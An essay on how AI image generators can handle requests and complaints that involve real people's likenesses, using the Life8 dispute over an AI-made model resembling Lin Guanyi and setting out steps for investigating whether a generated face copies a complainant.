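A woman wants to restore a photograph of her dead grandmother and put it on a birthday card. The company should comply, and tell her that any detail the old print had lost is invented. It should refuse if she asks for a video of her grandmother explaining a change to her will, since the obvious use is to deceive the other heirs.

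A user photographed his friends at a party, with a stranger in the background. He can have the stranger removed, which if anything protects her privacy, and he can have the picture brightened with her still in it. If he asks for an image of himself kissing her, the company should instead generate one of him kissing an invented woman who doesn't resemble her. If he insists on the stranger, the company should refuse.

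Another user uploads a photograph of his former partner in a winter coat and asks for a picture of her in a swimsuit. The company should refuse. He may well call her his wife, and the company can't check, so the rule has to apply to wives too. The rule should cover any change that uncovers her body or makes her clothing tighter or more transparent, because most of the sexualised requests on X didn't involve swimwear. She can still approve the picture through the link, if the service allows swimwear at all.

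The company should refuse if the man in the clerk's department has no photograph but asks for the vodka scene using the clerk's full name and employer. It should not drop the name and deliver the picture anyway, because he has already revealed whom the picture is meant to show and can add her name in a caption himself. A novelist who asks for the same scene and gives only a character's first name should get it.

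If a user uploads a frame from a news video and asks to see a masked man's face, the company should refuse and explain that the model would have to make the face up. The company can still sharpen the rest of the frame. If the user says he is the masked man, in a costume, the company can ask for a photograph of his bare face and work from that after a live check.

A newspaper wants a picture for an article about the clerk's case. It doesn't need her face, and a realistic invented woman would be a poor substitute because readers might take her for the clerk or someone else in the department. The company should instead offer a drawing of an office with no visible faces. A chance resemblance would matter here even if the prompt named no one, because the article ties the figure to a real event.

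### The Life8 dispute

In the eighth case, which is real, the Taiwanese model and entertainer Lin Guanyi posted a video on 17 July 2026 about product pictures that the clothing brand Life8 had used on its website. 三立娛樂星聞's *Life8被抓包AI盜臉男模遭炎上！官方回應破綻百出「第一句就0分」急改口* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese entertainment news site, gives the fullest account. A friend had told Lin that the man in the pictures looked like him. Lin thought it was a coincidence until he noticed that the man had one single and one double eyelid, as Lin had before an operation. The man also had Lin's tattoo on the right side of his neck and stood the way Lin usually does at work.

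Life8 replied about half an hour later. It apologised and withdrew the image, but said that AI had made the image from instructions, that the image did not depict any particular person, and that nobody had deliberately used a particular person's photographs. Commenters asked what instruction had produced the tattoo. Life8 then wrote on Lin's Instagram that it had messaged him about portrait rights and licensing, and many people took this as an admission.

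Lin is better known than the clerk, but most of Life8's customers would not recognise him. He feared losing work because clients might see the flawed pictures and think his looks had changed, according to another Taiwanese report, 柯's *男模爆遭Life8用AI生成商品照 品牌一句話網氣炸炎上* (2026). Brands have a strong incentive to make such pictures, since AI-generated models cost at least 90% less than photo shoots, according to Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026).

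Whether the generator should have refused the original request depends on what Life8's staff typed or uploaded, which Life8 has not made public. If someone supplied a photograph of Lin, the picture was an unlicensed endorsement and the generator should have refused. If someone only described a man in a shirt, the generator had no reason to refuse, and if a check had found the match, generating a different face would have been enough.

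Chance is the least likely explanation for the matching tattoo. MIT Media Lab's *Your tattoos could protect you from AI deepfake videos for now* (2026) quotes digital image analyst Hany Farid, who says generative AI "struggles with details", including tattoos. If generators have trouble reproducing a tattoo they have been shown, they are very unlikely to invent the same one on the same side of the same man's neck. However, the article is about video, where details are harder to preserve than in a still image.

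But the tattoo doesn't prove that Life8 lied. Yarkoni and colleagues found that image models can memorise catalogue photographs and combine the tattoo from one with the hair from another. Lin has posed for many brands, and his old photographs may have been in a model's training data. A designer could then have typed an innocent prompt and got an image with Lin's neck and eyelids.

### When somebody complains

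The same questions apply when a person complains, except that the picture now exists and the company has time to investigate. The company first has to find out whether the picture was based on that person.

Most complainants can't find out for themselves whether AI was used to copy their face. In June 2026 the New Zealand model Elijah Timmins-Scanlon said that the clothing brand Huffer had used AI to blend his face with another model's. According to The Spinoff, Huffer's managing director called any likeness a "coincidence" and refused to tell reporters whether AI had made the picture. Zhou Baizi complained to the shopping platform, but the process was slow because, she said, she had to prove that she was herself. 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* (2026) describes an actress in Beijing who reported an AI-made drama whose lead closely matched her portraits. The producers denied it and took her to court.

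A company that runs a generator should therefore accept complaints privately and, before it investigates, ask only for the picture, one photograph of the complainant and a way to reach her.

1. **Establish whether its generator made the picture.** Images 2.5 adds two marks to its output. C2PA metadata is a signed record in the file that names the tool. SynthID is a watermark hidden in the pixels. A screenshot loses the metadata but may keep the watermark. If the company finds either mark, it can be fairly sure where the picture came from, but finding neither proves little, because someone may have edited the picture heavily. Neither mark shows whose face it is.
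2. **Find the request in the logs.** A watermark that carried a request number would make this quick. Otherwise, the company can search for near-copies among its recent outputs. The log should show the prompt, any uploaded photograph and any fine-tuned file. If the upload shows the complainant, the question is settled.
3. **Run the prompt again.** If the log contains no upload and no fine-tuned file, the company generates several hundred pictures from the same prompt with different noise. If her face keeps coming back, the model has probably learned it in training.
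4. **Compare her with other people.** The company scores the generated face against her photographs and against those of perhaps a thousand consenting strangers of similar age, sex and origin. A reviewer then looks for details that a lookalike would not share, such as a scar, a tattoo or the exact fall of a sleeve in one of her photographs.

The details in the fourth step matter more than the score, because people complain only when they see a resemblance. Suppose a million people see an advertisement, and one person in 50,000 looks as much like the model in it as the complainant does. Then about 20 viewers could make the same complaint in good faith, even if the generator invented the face. If one in 5,000 people has a similar tattoo in the same place, the expected number of viewers who match on both is 20 divided by 5,000, or 0.004. These figures are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes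 that tattoos and faces vary independently, but it shows why the tattoo on Lin's neck is better evidence than his eyes.

| What the company finds | Probable origin | What it should do, besides dealing with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| An upload that shows the complainant | Supplied photo | Act against the user if the scene broke the rules |
| A fine-tuned file that draws her face | Fine-tuning | Block the file |
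| No upload, but her face recurs from the prompt | Recall from training | Block or reword the prompt, and repair the model |
| No upload, varied faces, no shared details | Chance | Tell her so, and explain how it checked |
| No logs | Unknown | Decide from the shared details alone |

The logs are a privacy risk too, because they contain the photographs that users uploaded. A company could delete uploads after a few months and keep them longer only when somebody complains. Brands that buy pictures from a generator should keep the prompt and source files for as long as they use a picture. If Life8 had been able to show its instructions, it could have answered the commenters' question about the tattoo the same afternoon.

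When the company behind the generator no longer controls the picture, the website that displays it has to act. Zhang Yonghui, a lawyer whom the Nanjing paper asked about Zhou's complaint, wants platforms to improve their review of AI pictures. He said people in her position face three difficulties: AI edits are hard to see without a forensic examination, it is hard to prove that a body without a face is distinctive, and the seller holds the sales figures. He advises having a notary record the page at once, before the seller can change it, and then applying for a forensic examination of whether the two pictures share a source.

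If people who know the complainant recognise her in a picture and the scene would harm her, the website should take the picture down while the investigation continues, even if the resemblance may turn out to be chance. A shop that has to replace a product picture loses very little. The origin of the resemblance matters for later decisions, such as whether the shop owes her a fee, whether the user loses his account and whether the developer has to repair its model.
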